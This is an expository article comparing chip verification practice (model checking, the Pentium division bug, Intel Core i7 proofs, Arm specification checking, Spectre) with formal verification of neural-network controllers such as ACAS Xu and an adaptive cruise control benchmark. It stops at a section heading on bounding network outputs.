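# Hardware verification as a model for checking learned controllers

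## How chip designs are checked and what a learned controller is

In hardware verification, engineers check that a chip design meets its specification, the written statement of what it must and must not do. They do most of this work before a factory makes the first chip, because a mistake in silicon is slow and expensive to correct. In simulation, they run a software model of the design on many inputs and look for wrong results. In model checking, a program takes a property, which is one precise statement derived from the specification, and either proves that every possible run of the design satisfies it or produces a counterexample, a run that violates it. In equivalence checking, a program proves that two versions of a design give the same outputs.

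Over the past decade, researchers have tried versions of all three methods on learned controllers. A learned controller is a neural network, or a system built on one, that chooses actions from observations and got its behaviour from training. Examples include a network that steers a drone and a language model that operates software. Chip design is an appealing model because chip engineers have a working practice for checking machines with far more possible states than anyone could test. Whether that practice works for learned controllers depends on whether its assumptions about chips also hold for them.

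### A chip as a finite state machine

A digital chip computes in steps, one for each tick of its clock. Between ticks it holds information in registers, which consist of one-bit storage cells that engineers call flops. Everything else is combinational logic, networks of AND, OR and NOT gates that have no memory. Singhal (2025), in *Formal Verification (FV) in Chip Design*, gives the usual mathematical form. A design has *m* input bits *x* and *p* flops holding bits *y*. Each flop *j* has a next-state function *g*, and each output *i* has a function *f*:

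*y*ⱼ(t+1) = *g*ⱼ(*x*(t), *y*(t))

output *i* at time t = *f*ᵢ(*x*(t), *y*(t))

This is a finite state machine. Its state is the combined contents of all p flops, so it has 2ᵖ possible states, and the past affects its future behavior only through what the flops now hold.

Singhal works through a circuit small enough to check by hand. It has one input bit, *a*, a two-bit register, *st*, and a one-bit register, *b*. All three flops start at 0. The property is that whenever *st* holds 01, *b* holds 0. Starting from the reset state and following both values of *a* at every step gives this table:

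| State now (*st*, *b*) | Next state if *a* = 0 | Next state if *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00, 0 | 01, 0 | 00, 1 |
| 00, 1 | 01, 0 | 00, 0 |
| 01, 0 | 10, 0 | 10, 1 |
| 10, 0 | 10, 0 | 00, 1 |
| 10, 1 | 10, 0 | 00, 0 |

Every state on the right also appears on the left, so the search is over. These five states are the reachable set, meaning all the states the circuit can reach. The one state that would violate the property (*st* = 01 with *b* = 1) is not among them, so the property holds for every input sequence of any length. Simulation could not establish this, because any simulation stops after a finite number of steps.

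Model checking gets harder as designs grow, because each extra flop doubles the number of states. Thirty flops give more than a billion. Practical model checkers use algorithms that avoid listing states one at a time, but they still run out of time or memory on large designs. Singhal therefore lists three possible results: a proof, a counterexample, or an inconclusive run in which the tool found no violation within the first *N* steps.

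### From specification to silicon

Intel's design flow is a fair example of how the methods fit together. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) reports that a new processor took over 500 engineers two to three years. Designers start from the specification and write a register-transfer level (RTL) description by hand. This is program-like text that names the registers and the logic that updates them at each clock cycle. The RTL for one major block of an Intel processor, which the company calls a cluster, is a few hundred thousand lines long. Software tools then translate the RTL into gates and flops, and the gates into a layout, the geometric pattern that the factory prints. Sending the finished design to the factory is called tape-out. Engineers then usually work on real chips for another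 nine to twelve months before the product is ready to sell.

Engineers use simulation and model checking to check the first step, in which people translate the specification into RTL. They use equivalence checking for the later steps. Once they trust the RTL, a proof that the gates compute the same functions lets them trust the gates too, without repeating the earlier checks.

Engineers check chip designs mostly by simulation. They list the situations they consider interesting, generate random inputs within written constraints, and measure functional coverage, which is how many of the listed situations the runs have hit. Code called a checker compares the results with a reference model to decide whether each run met the specification. Kaivola and colleagues call simulation very powerful in practice but note its limits. A single floating-point instruction with two 80-bit operands has 2¹⁶⁰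 possible inputs. Simulation of the full Core i7 chip ran at two to three clock cycles per second, while the finished chip ran at 2.66 billion. All the simulation that a large server farm performed before the design went to manufacturing covered no more than a few minutes of running time on one real processor.

### Why the industry turned to proof

In 1994 an arithmetic error in Intel's Pentium processor showed the consequences of those limits. The processor, released the year before, returned wrong answers for about one in nine billion random divisions. For example, it gave 1.33374 for 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727, when the correct quotient begins 1.33382.

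Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, traced the fault to the transistors. The Pentium produced quotients in base 4, one digit per step, with digits from −2 to 2. At each step the circuit held a partial remainder *p* and looked up the next digit *q* in a table, using the leading bits of *p* and of the divisor *d*. It then computed the next remainder:

*p*′ = 4(*p* − *qd*)

The method works as long as *p*/*d* stays between −8/3 and 8/3, and a correct digit always keeps it there. If *p*/*d* is 2.5, subtracting the digit 2 leaves 0.5, and multiplying by 4 gives 2. Five of the table's 2,048 entries held 0 when they should have held 2. Subtracting 0 leaves 2.5, and multiplying by 4 gives 10, which is so far outside the range that no later digit can bring it back.

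The range from −8/3 to 8/3 is an example of an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains the starting states and that no step can leave. Checking that every usable table entry preserves the range covers all divisions at once, including the one in nine billion that the faulty chip got wrong. Random testing finds a bad entry only if a test happens to use it, and the rest of the circuit made that extremely unlikely.

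Intel's testers found the error in May 1994 and judged it trivial. Thomas Nicely, a professor working on number theory, noticed it independently that October. Intel offered in December to replace every faulty chip, after a public outcry and after IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers. Intel's *1994 Annual Report* records a pretax charge of $475 million for replacements and write-offs.

The cause of the gap in the table is still disputed, and it affects which method would have caught the error. Intel blamed a script that dropped a few entries while loading the table into the circuit. If so, equivalence checking between the intended table and the circuit would have exposed the error. Shirriff read the transistor pattern under a microscope and found sixteen missing entries, eleven of them harmless, along a boundary that someone had calculated wrongly. In that case the circuit matched the table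 that Intel's engineers had generated, and only a comparison with the mathematics of division would have caught the error. Shirriff's account seems more plausible, because a copying error is unlikely to remove entries along a boundary. Robert Colwell, who designed a later Intel processor, gave a third account, in which engineers had a faulty proof that a smaller table was safe and the testers trusted it. Shirriff rejects this account because in it the Pentium inherits its table from the Intel 486, which had none.

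Singhal recalls that the bug led both chip companies and venture capitalists to start funding formal verification, the general name for checking by proof. Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) date Intel's focus on proving arithmetic circuits correct to the same event. For years, though, Intel ran its proofs on top of a full simulation effort, which found most of the bugs first and got most of the credit.

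The Core i7 project changed the arrangement for one cluster, the execution cluster, which carries out the computation for more than 2,700 distinct microinstructions (the small operations into which a processor breaks a program's instructions). Kaivola and colleagues kept simulation for early exercise of the design and for a moderate amount of stress testing, and dropped coverage-driven testing entirely. In its place they used symbolic simulation, in which an input bit can be a variable instead of a 0 or a 1, so that one run covers every value. For each microinstruction *op*, and each port through which it could enter the cluster, they proved a statement of this form:

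*D* ∧ *D*ₑ ∧ *D*ᵢ ⇒ *result* = *spec*(*op*, *operands*)

If certain constraints hold, the circuit's result equals the one given by the formal specification. These constraints are very important and easy to overlook. Circuit designers optimise their code using what they know about operating conditions, often to the point where it is "almost wrong", as Kaivola and colleagues put it. The team proved the internal constraints, *D*ᵢ, with an inductive invariant of roughly 800 parts. The constraints on the cluster's surroundings, *D*ₑ, were assumptions about the rest of the chip. To test these assumptions, the team turned them into checkers and ran them during full-chip simulation, which led to many corrections.

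The work took about twenty person-years, about the same as a conventional testing team would have needed, or slightly more. Three bugs reached silicon, the fewest of any cluster on the chip, and full-chip testing caught two others that the proofs had missed. The team missed two of the five because it had not finished the relevant proofs in time, and the other three because the formal specifications were incorrect. In one of those three cases, the RTL and the specification had both inherited material from an earlier project and lacked the same intended change, so they matched even though both were wrong.

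The result is impressive, but it may not generalise widely. Execution units are mostly self-contained pipelines, the kind of circuit that suits symbolic simulation best, and the team had code and experience from several earlier processors. Intel continued the practice. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021) describes thorough proof of execution engines as standard in virtually all the company's Core projects, and Kaivola and Bar Kama (2022) report in *Timed Causal Fanin Analysis for Symbolic Circuit Simulation* that symbolic simulation had been the main method for over twenty years.

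### The industry's record in 2026

Chip projects overall are doing much worse than that cluster might suggest. Siemens EDA, which sells verification software, has surveyed the industry with Wilson Research Group since 2007. One of the survey's main measures is first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version of a chip is good enough for production without a costly second attempt. In *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), Harry Foster, Siemens EDA's chief scientist for verification, reports a rate of 5%, down from 14.4% in 2024.

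The 5% figure applies only to the 320 of the survey's 604 participants who work on custom chips, according to Siemens EDA's executive summary of the *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). The other 284 work on field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose logic the customer can reconfigure. If all 320 answered the question, 5% is about sixteen people. Makers of processors and AI accelerators, whose designs are among the hardest to get right, took part in especially large numbers.

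Foster warns against inferring a cause for the decline. Designs now contain more processors, more software, and more safety and security requirements, and because these increased together, the survey cannot separate their effects. Comparison with earlier years is harder still. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*, a trade-press report, gives 24% for the 2022 survey, but Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) reports that recruitment switched from industry lists to a sample provider starting with the 2024 survey. Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024), however, still describes a sample drawn from acquired industry lists. The fall from 14.4% to 5% is the safer comparison because both figures come from surveys after the switch, although some questions in 2024 had many missing answers.

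Even with generous allowance for all this, most first attempts at a chip fail, so the model that AI researchers hope to borrow also misses faults. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) plausibly suggests that a product may fail when hardware, software and workload are combined, even if each block is correct, coverage is complete and the formal properties pass. This is an interpretation rather than a measurement, but it fits the Core i7 experience, where one of the three escaped bugs was in the protocol between two clusters, which the execution cluster had implemented correctly.

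### Neural networks and feedback loops

A neural network is a function assembled from simple arithmetic. It takes a list of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and adds a constant called a bias. In many networks the unit then applies a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes a positive number through unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. For a whole layer, with weights *W*, biases *b* and inputs *h*, this is:

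*h*′ = max(0, *Wh* + *b*)

The last layer usually omits the ReLU and gives the network's outputs. Without ReLUs, the layers would collapse into a single weighted sum. With them, the network can compute functions whose graphs bend, such as the absolute value of *x*, which is the sum of two units computing max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*). Training adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the network's error on examples or to raise a score. Unlike a line of RTL, whose author can explain what it is for, a single weight generally has no such explanation.

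A controller acts on something, which engineers call the plant whether it is an aircraft, a car or a chemical reactor. At each step the controller *N* receives an observation of the plant's state *s* and chooses an action *u*, the plant responds, and the new state produces the next observation:

*u*(t) = *N*(observation of *s*(t))

*s*(t+1) = *F*(*s*(t), *u*(t))

This feedback loop has the same structure as a chip's state machine, with *F* in place of the next-state logic. However, its state usually consists of real-valued quantities such as positions and speeds, and *F* is somebody's description of the physical world, whereas a chip's next-state functions are the design itself. Checking the network alone is not enough, because a series of individually reasonable actions can still bring the plant to an unsafe state.

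The field's standard example is a set of networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system, sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration, issues one of five advisories about a nearby aircraft: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. Its designers computed good advisories in advance for a fine grid of encounters and stored them in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is large for aircraft electronics. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to approximate the table in under three megabytes. Each network covers one previous advisory and one range of times until the two aircraft reach the same altitude.

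Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each and outputs a score for each advisory. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. These networks were a research prototype. They became the common test case because they are public and small, and some of the things they must not do are easy to state, such as reporting no conflict when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching.

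Intel also had a table that was too big for the Pentium, and compressed its 2,048 entries into a circuit of 112 rows. That compression was exact, so one could in principle compare the circuit with the table entry by entry and reject any difference. The ACAS Xu networks only approximate their table, so somebody has to decide which differences are acceptable.

### Finite, fixed and fully specifiable

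Chip verification depends on three assumptions: the design is finite, it is fixed, and engineers can specify it fully. All three are harder to apply to a learned controller, though to different degrees.

Like a chip, the network has a finite number of possible inputs. Five inputs stored as 32-bit numbers have 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, the same number that Kaivola and colleagues gave for one floating-point instruction. Each of the 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network either passes its input or blocks it, which gives at most 2³⁰⁰ patterns, and within any one pattern the network computes a plain weighted sum. Chip engineers routinely deal with numbers this large. The states of the plant, an aircraft in moving air, cannot be listed, so any proof about the loop has to use a mathematical description of the plant instead.

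A proof holds only for the version that somebody analysed. Intel's RTL changed constantly during development, so the Core i7 team reran a selection of its proofs every night and all of them every week. Tape-out then froze most of the logic, though since the mid-1990s Intel has been able to patch a processor's built-in microcode after sale. A chip designer's edit usually touches one part of the design and leaves most of the old proofs valid, whereas retraining can change every weight in a network at once. Some controllers keep learning while in use, so there may never be a final version to check.

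The third assumption, that a complete specification exists, looks the weakest. Division has one, since mathematics and a published rounding standard determine the right answer for every pair of operands. Intel's instruction set takes two volumes to describe, and the Core i7 team still traced three of its five missed bugs to incorrect specifications. An ACAS Xu network can at least be checked against the original table. Nobody has a comparable specification for a car in city traffic or a language model carrying out tasks on a computer, and developers often turn to training precisely because they cannot write one.

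## From a written specification to properties that can be checked

Chip engineers write most of a specification in prose, but a model checker works only on formulas. Someone has to translate the prose into formulas, and every later proof depends on how well they do it. A typical sentence is "every request is granted within three cycles", which might come from the description of an arbiter, the circuit that decides which part of a chip may use a shared connection next.

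### From a sentence to an assertion

Let *req*(t) be 1 when a request arrives in clock cycle t, and let *gnt*(t) be 1 when the arbiter grants access. The sentence then becomes, for every cycle t:

*req*(t) ⇒ *gnt*(t+1) ∨ *gnt*(t+2) ∨ *gnt*(t+3)

In SystemVerilog, a language that designers use for RTL, this fits on one line:

`assert property (@(posedge clk) req |-> ##[1:3] gnt);`

The part before the arrow is the trigger. The part after it means that a grant follows one to three clock ticks later. Engineers call such a statement an assertion.

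The formula defines details that the sentence left open. A grant in the same cycle as the request does not count, and one grant can answer several requests. If requests arrive in cycles 0, 1 and 2 and the arbiter issues a single grant in cycle 3, the assertion passes. That is correct if one component was repeating its request, but not if the three requests were separate pieces of work, because the arbiter has then lost two of them. The sentence does not specify which case applies, so whoever writes the assertion has to ask the architect or guess.

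To check the assertion, a tool can add a two-flop counter, *age*, to the design. The counter holds the number of cycles that the oldest unanswered request has waited, from 0 (nothing waiting) to 3. The assertion fails exactly when the design reaches a state in which *age* is 3 and *gnt* is 0. This turns a question about timing into one about reachable states, the kind that Singhal's table answered.

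Gaps in the prose cause more trouble in larger systems. In *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking*, Fritzsch, Schmid and Wagner (2020) describe turning BMW documents into 38 formulas. The documents covered the logic that picks a fallback mode when part of an automated car fails. Many requirements resembled the arbiter's: after a failure, the system had to switch to a given mode within a certain number of steps, each representing 10 milliseconds. The team had to check 42 failures singly and in pairs, 1,806 cases in all. However, the specification was not fully clear about whether two failures had to overlap in time or whether their order mattered. The team filled these gaps with assumptions, such as that each failure occurs only once in a run. Their results, which cover runs of up to 70 steps, therefore apply to the system as the team understood it from BMW's documents.

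The arbiter's property is a safety property, meaning that a finite piece of a run is enough to show a violation. Once three cycles have passed without a grant, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. Without the deadline, "every request is eventually granted" is a liveness property, which requires something good to happen eventually. No finite run is enough to show a violation, because the grant might still come in the next cycle. In a finite state machine, a counterexample is a run that returns to an earlier state while the request is still waiting, and so can repeat the same loop forever.

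Engineers often prefer a deadline, partly because simulation can then catch a violation and partly because a grant that arrives after a year is useless. With learned controllers, another reason is that the plant's state may never repeat exactly, so there may be no loop to find.

### Assumptions and vacuous passes

An arbiter that serves one component per cycle cannot serve four within three cycles if all four request access at once. The property therefore needs a statement about the inputs, such as "at most three components have requests waiting at any time". SystemVerilog has a separate keyword, `assume`, for such statements. The tool must prove the assertions for every run in which the assumptions hold. Neighbouring blocks must satisfy the assumptions about a block's inputs, so engineers can assert them of those blocks or test them in simulation as the Core i7 team did.

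Assumptions can also make an assertion pass trivially. An assertion of the form "trigger ⇒ consequence" is true whenever the trigger is false. If no run contains a request, the arbiter passes even if its grant wire is cut. Engineers call this a vacuous pass. In Singhal's small circuit, for example, the register *st* never holds 11, so a tool would prove that *b* holds 0 whenever *st* holds 11, and would also prove that *b* holds 1. The cause is often an assumption that is too strong. If two assumptions contradict each other, no runs remain and every assertion passes.

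To check whether a pass is vacuous, engineers usually ask the tool for a run in which the trigger occurs. If the tool proves that no such run exists, the pass was vacuous. Engineers can also damage the design on purpose, for example by fixing the grant signal at 0, and see whether the assertion fails. If it still passes after serious damage, it was not checking much.

### Keeping a safe distance

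The same steps apply to a learned controller. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe twelve test problems from an annual comparison of tools that verify neural networks in feedback loops. One is adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another along a road. A network with five layers of 20 units reads the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the gap to the lead car and the relative speed. Ten times a second it chooses an acceleration. The lead car suddenly brakes, and the requirement in prose is to keep a safe distance. The formal version is:

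*D*_rel(t) ≥ 10 + 1.4 *v*_ego(t), for all t from 0 to 5 seconds

Here *D*_rel is the gap in metres and *v*_ego is the following car's speed in metres per second. The safe distance is 10 metres plus the distance the following car travels in 1.4 seconds. At 30 m/s that is 52 metres.

This inequality is the assertion, and the rest of the problem consists of assumptions. The lead car starts between 90 and 110 metres along the road and the follower between 10 and 11, so the starting gap is 79 to 100 metres. The lead car starts at 32 to 32.2 m/s and the follower at 30 to 30.2. From time zero, the lead car is under a constant command to slow down at 2 m/s². Equations describe how each car responds to commands and to air drag. The network receives the gap and the speeds without sensor error.

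Sasaki and colleagues introduce the benchmark's property as a check for a collision within five seconds, but the formula is much stricter. A car travelling at 30 m/s, 45 metres behind the lead car, violates it without being close to a crash. The formula is also lenient in one respect, because it stops applying after five seconds, when the lead car is still travelling at about 23 m/s.

Because the window is only five seconds, a proof of this property is weak evidence that the network has learned to brake. A follower that ignored the lead car and held its starting speed would also satisfy the property. According to the benchmark's equations, even from the worst starting position the gap would still be about 67 metres after five seconds, against a required 52. The follower would first break the rule about a second and a half later, so a seven-second window would make a better test. Damaging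 the controller on purpose, as chip engineers do with their designs, would have exposed the problem quickly. The benchmark is still useful for comparing tools, which have to handle the network and the physics whatever the answer is.

### Conditions on one decision and on a whole run

The simplest properties of a network concern a single decision. They require that if the input *x* meets a condition *P*, the output *y* = *N*(*x*) meets a condition *Q*. Most tools read such properties from a file in VNN-LIB, a shared text format, and the network from another file, usually in ONNX format.

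A VNN-LIB query describes a counterexample to the property being checked. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a tool proves the property by showing that no input fits this description. The following example query for the cruise network is not part of either competition. It checks the property that the car must not accelerate when it is already too close and not falling back.

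```
(declare-network cruise
  (declare-input  X real [1,5])
  (declare-output Y real [1,1]))
(assert (== X[0,0] 30.0))     ; set speed
(assert (== X[0,1] 1.4))      ; time gap
(assert (>= X[0,2] 20.0))     ; own speed, lower limit
(assert (<= X[0,2] 35.0))     ; own speed, upper limit
(assert (>= X[0,3] 0.0))      ; gap is not negative
(assert (<= X[0,3] (+ 10.0 (* 1.4 X[0,2]))))  ; too close
(assert (<= X[0,4] 0.0))      ; lead car no faster
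(assert (> Y[0,0] 0.0))       ; accelerates anyway
```

A tool either finds five numbers that satisfy every line, which form a counterexample, or proves that no such numbers exist. It is easy to produce a vacuous pass by mistake. If somebody swaps the two speed limits, no speed is both above 35 and below 20, so the tool reports a proof whatever the network does.

The query uses version 2.0 of the format, for which *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives a full mathematical definition. Version 1.0 had no official grammar, so different tools accepted incompatible variants. It allowed only one network with one input and one output, and it did not precisely define what a query meant. Version 2.0 defines both the grammar and the meaning, and Roy and colleagues checked the definitions for consistency in Agda, a program for machine-checked mathematics. A query can now name several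 networks, constrain values inside hidden layers, and declare that two networks have the same structure but different weights, which helps when comparing a network before and after retraining.

Version 2.0 also requires people to state what kind of numbers they mean. A deployed network rounds its results because it computes in floating-point arithmetic, while many tools treat the numbers as exact. The word `real` explicitly allows tools to do this, and anyone who uses it in a query accepts that the result may not hold for the network as deployed.

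Rounding has caused confusion. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP, an annual contest for these tools, accepted counterexamples that slightly missed the stated conditions, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could be right under the rules. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 rules require the counterexample's input to meet the conditions exactly. All benchmarks in the contest's regular track came with a 2.0 version, and the tools could handle most of them.

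The cruise property itself does not fit this format directly, because it concerns five seconds of driving and not one decision. For whole runs, researchers often use signal temporal logic, which adds time limits to ordinary conditions. G means "always" and F means "at some point", so the cruise property is:

G₍₀,₅₎ (*D*_rel ≥ 10 + 1.4 *v*_ego)

Sasaki and colleagues also describe a problem in which a cart on a spring must reach a target region within five seconds, written as F₍₀,₅₎ (state in target). The deadline makes this, strictly speaking, a safety property, though it reads like a liveness property.

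Signal temporal logic can also give a run a score instead of a pass or fail. For the cruise property, the score is the smallest value of *D*_rel − 10 − 1.4 *v*_ego during the five seconds. From the worst starting position, the car that never brakes scores about 15 metres. The score helps with testing because a search program can look for runs with lower and lower scores until one fails.

### Tasks that nobody can specify

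Properties of the cruise network are easier to specify because it receives the gap as a number. A car with a camera receives a grid of pixel values, and the property "report a pedestrian whenever there is one" needs a condition on those pixels that is true exactly when the picture shows a pedestrian. That condition would have to cover people in raincoats, half hidden behind vans, and at dusk. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues consider it very hard, and perhaps impossible, to formally specify a task that mimics human perception.

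They suggest specifying the whole system instead. For an automatic emergency brake, their property is:

G (car moving ⇒ distance to any object > Δ)

This formula refers to positions in the physical world, which an environment model can represent. It doesn't mention pixels or define a pedestrian, and it applies however the car perceives its surroundings. The whole system is hard to check because it is so large. Engineers handle large chips by giving each block its own specification and checking the blocks separately, but here the most important block, the neural network, has no specification. Seshia and colleagues can work backwards from the system property to find the kinds of input on which the network's mistakes would matter. They describe the result as guidance on where to look for counterexamples, not as a specification for the network.

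Another approach is to require consistency, which people can define without saying what the right answer is. A network is robust if it gives similar outputs for any two inputs that differ by less than some small amount. Robustness has become a very common property to verify, partly because it is so easy to write down. The guarantee is limited, though, because a network that never reports a pedestrian also satisfies it.

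Small changes to pixels are also a poor match for the changes that matter on a road. Seshia and colleagues therefore propose semantic robustness. Let *s* describe a scene in terms such as the positions of cars and people, and let *R*(*s*) be the picture that a rendering program makes from it. The requirement is that similar scenes lead to similar outputs:

*s* ≈ *s*′ ⇒ *N*(*R*(*s*)) ≈ *N*(*R*(*s*′))

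This is closer to what a driver would care about, but it says nothing about pictures that the rendering program cannot produce.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) offers a more direct substitute for the missing definition. It uses a second network, called a specification network, trained for a narrow task such as recognising one kind of object. A property could then require the driving network to slow the car whenever the specification network detects a stop sign. A tool can check this, since both networks are mathematical functions. However, any mistake in the specification network carries over to the proof. If both networks learned from similar pictures, they may well miss the same signs, and the proof would not reveal it. Something like this happened in the Core i7 project, where a circuit matched its specification but both derived from the same outdated source.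 The paper suggests that regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV might supply the specification networks, which would at least make them more independent.

Some researchers try to avoid writing specifications by hand. *AutoSpec* (2024) presents a system that generates specifications for networks automatically, and reports that in four domains these did better than specifications defined by experts. This is encouraging for people who have plenty of data and little time. But any specification inferred from examples has little basis in situations the examples leave out, and people often want a proof for those situations.

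### Faults in chip specifications

Chip engineers start from imperfect specifications. The most important one for a processor is its instruction set architecture, which defines what each instruction does and which all software relies on. Arm, whose processor designs are in most mobile phones, spent years improving its own. *Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture* (Reid, 2016) describes a five-year project to generate an executable version from the same material as the printed manual. A computer can run an executable specification like a program, so Arm could test it. According to Arm (2017), the version for microcontrollers, called v8-M, had a test suite of 3,500 programs that ran more than 250 million instructions.

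*Formal validation of the Arm v8-M specification* explains that an executable specification is good at defining what happens but bad at stating what must never happen. Somebody could add a feature that broke a basic security guarantee, and the tests might not catch it. The manual's English text did contain such guarantees, and Reid turned them into 61 formal statements: 38 invariants, which should hold in every state, and 23 other properties. Reid then translated the specification's 15,000 lines into about 500,000 lines of logic and used an automatic solver to check whether all the invariants hold after the processor powers on and whether, if they all hold before a step, the invariants and the other properties hold after it. If both checks succeed, the invariants together form an inductive invariant, like the range that protects the Pentium's division.

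With the chip's optional security extension switched off, the solver proved 36 of the 38 invariants and 21 of the 23 properties for a step. One property failed, and the other three proofs ran out of time. Reid points out that an unproved invariant undermines every proof that assumes it, and so treats the method as a way to find bugs and not yet as a guarantee. *Who guards the guards?* (Reid, 2017) reports twelve bugs in a specification that Arm had already tested extensively. Two were security bugs, and Arm fixed all twelve.

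Reid could find these bugs because the manual contained two descriptions of the same thing, one executable and one in English, and they disagreed. The Spectre attacks, which became public in January 2018, exploited something the specification did not cover.

When a program has to check whether a position *x* lies inside a list before reading it, the processor may save time by predicting that the check will succeed and reading ahead. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed how to exploit this. The attacker supplies many valid positions, which trains the processor to predict success, and then supplies one that points at a secret byte outside the list. The processor reads the secret and uses it to choose a location in a second list, which it also reads. When the check fails, the processor discards both values, but the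 second location stays in the cache, a small fast memory that keeps recently used data. The attacker then times a read from each possible location, and the fast one reveals the secret. The paper confirmed the problem on processors from Intel and AMD and on Arm-based chips from Samsung and Qualcomm.

The processor meets its specification, since every register ends up holding the value it should. Lowe-Power, Akella and colleagues (2018) stress in *A Case for Exposing Extra-Architectural State in the ISA* that the attacks did not depend on an incorrect implementation. Hill, Masters and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectre and Meltdown Processor Security Vulnerabilities*, trace this gap in the specification to IBM's System/360 of 1964. Since then, computer makers have defined correctness as producing the right results, however long they take. A processor could therefore be proved to meet its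 instruction set specification and still be open to Spectre.

Hill and colleagues called for a new kind of specification that would also rule out leaks through timing. *Global Microprocessor Correctness in the Presence of Transient Execution* (Walter, Athanasiou and Manolios, 2025) makes some progress by adding an imaginary instruction that reports whether a given address is in the cache. The specification allows either answer for memory that the program may use, which leaves designers free to build the cache as they like, but it allows only "no" for memory that the program may not use. A processor that pulls forbidden data into its cache while guessing therefore violates the specification. This rule deals with Meltdown, a close relative of Spectre, but Spectre itself needs a more elaborate version. The definitions cover only leaks through the cache, and Walter and colleagues tried them on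 deliberately minimal processor models, so applying them to commercial processors is still a long way off.

### Specification bugs

Yoav Hollander calls this kind of failure a specification bug, which *Spec bugs* (Hollander, 2025) defines as "a failure of the stated requirements to capture what we actually want". Hollander worked on checking electronic systems before founding Foretellix, which sells testing tools for autonomous vehicles. Hollander's examples include Spectre and a military targeting device that reset its coordinates after a battery change, which led soldiers to call a fatal air strike on themselves.

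In the clearest case, a delivery robot stood still at the edge of a pavement and blocked a woman in a wheelchair from getting off the road. Hollander suspects that nobody had considered that a robot could be dangerous by doing nothing. The emergency-brake property from Seshia and colleagues shows how easily a specification can miss this danger. It applies only while the vehicle is moving, so a stationary robot satisfies it vacuously. That condition seems reasonable, since a parked car cannot be at fault when somebody walks up to it. A check for vacuous passes would not have revealed the gap, because the robot moves at other times and triggers the property then.

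Hollander thinks that learned controllers make the problem worse. Teams that train one network to do all the driving often begin with almost no specification beyond imitating good human drivers and being safer than they are, then add requirements as they discover failures. Hollander calls specification bugs perhaps the biggest killer in AI-based autonomy, but supports this with examples rather than a count, and sells products that address the problem. The more modest point that people cannot list all such bugs in advance seems hard to dispute, since the bugs are obvious only afterwards.

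Hollander's remedy is to look for problems that the written requirements don't cover. Testers randomly combine unusual conditions, such as odd traffic, bad weather and equipment faults, and look for warning signs as well as crashes. When they find a specification bug, they try to generalise it. For example, the blocked pavement might lead them to consider a stationary car that obstructs people fleeing a tsunami. This method works only if a person or program can recognise a bad outcome that no requirement mentions, so it still depends on human judgement.

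### Translating requirements automatically

Language models can now draft formal properties from prose, which removes much of the tedious work, but it is still hard to tell whether a draft is right. For the arbiter, a model might produce a formula that allows a fourth cycle, or one that accepts a grant in the same cycle as the request. It might also join the two halves with "and" instead of "implies", which would require a new request in every cycle. All of these errors would pass a syntax check because the formulas are valid SystemVerilog. A fair measure of accuracy has to compare meanings, for example by using a solver to check whether any run satisfies only one of the draft and an expert's version. This comparison still assumes that the expert understood the sentence correctly, and the arbiter's sentence has more than one reasonable reading.

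Someone therefore has to read the result. Hollander reports that AI already helps engineers write formal descriptions of driving scenarios. The engineers want to keep these as readable scenarios with comments, and trust neither temporal logic nor the prompts that produced the text. Reid faced a similar problem at Arm and wrote the second specification in a form that processor designers could review without expertise in proof.

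Reid also took care that the two specifications would not share the same mistakes. This precaution deserves more attention as language models take over more of the work. If one model writes a controller's code and also translates its requirements, a single misreading can end up in both, and the proof will succeed despite the error.

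## Proving a property of the network on its own

Combinational logic is the easiest part of a chip to check because its outputs depend only on its current inputs. The same is true of one pass through a neural network, so a tool only has to determine whether any allowed input leads to an output that breaks the property.

The standard test properties come from *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which defines ten for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. The third covers an aircraft approaching the drone from close ahead. The aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and its relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, which means almost head-on. The drone flies at 980 feet per second or more and the other aircraft at 960 or more. The network's advisory is the option with the lowest score, so under these conditions "clear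 of conflict" must not score lowest.

Reluplex, the tool in that paper, extends the simplex method, a classic procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, lets them disagree for a while, and repairs the disagreements one at a time. Only when a unit keeps needing repair does the tool consider its two cases, on and off, separately. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 VNN-COMP contest, the limit was about two minutes per property. Three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, and the winner often needed about two seconds. (The counterexamples are not 47 newly found bugs. The contest applies the first four properties to all 45 networks, including some for which the original work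 did not check them.)

### Bounding the output

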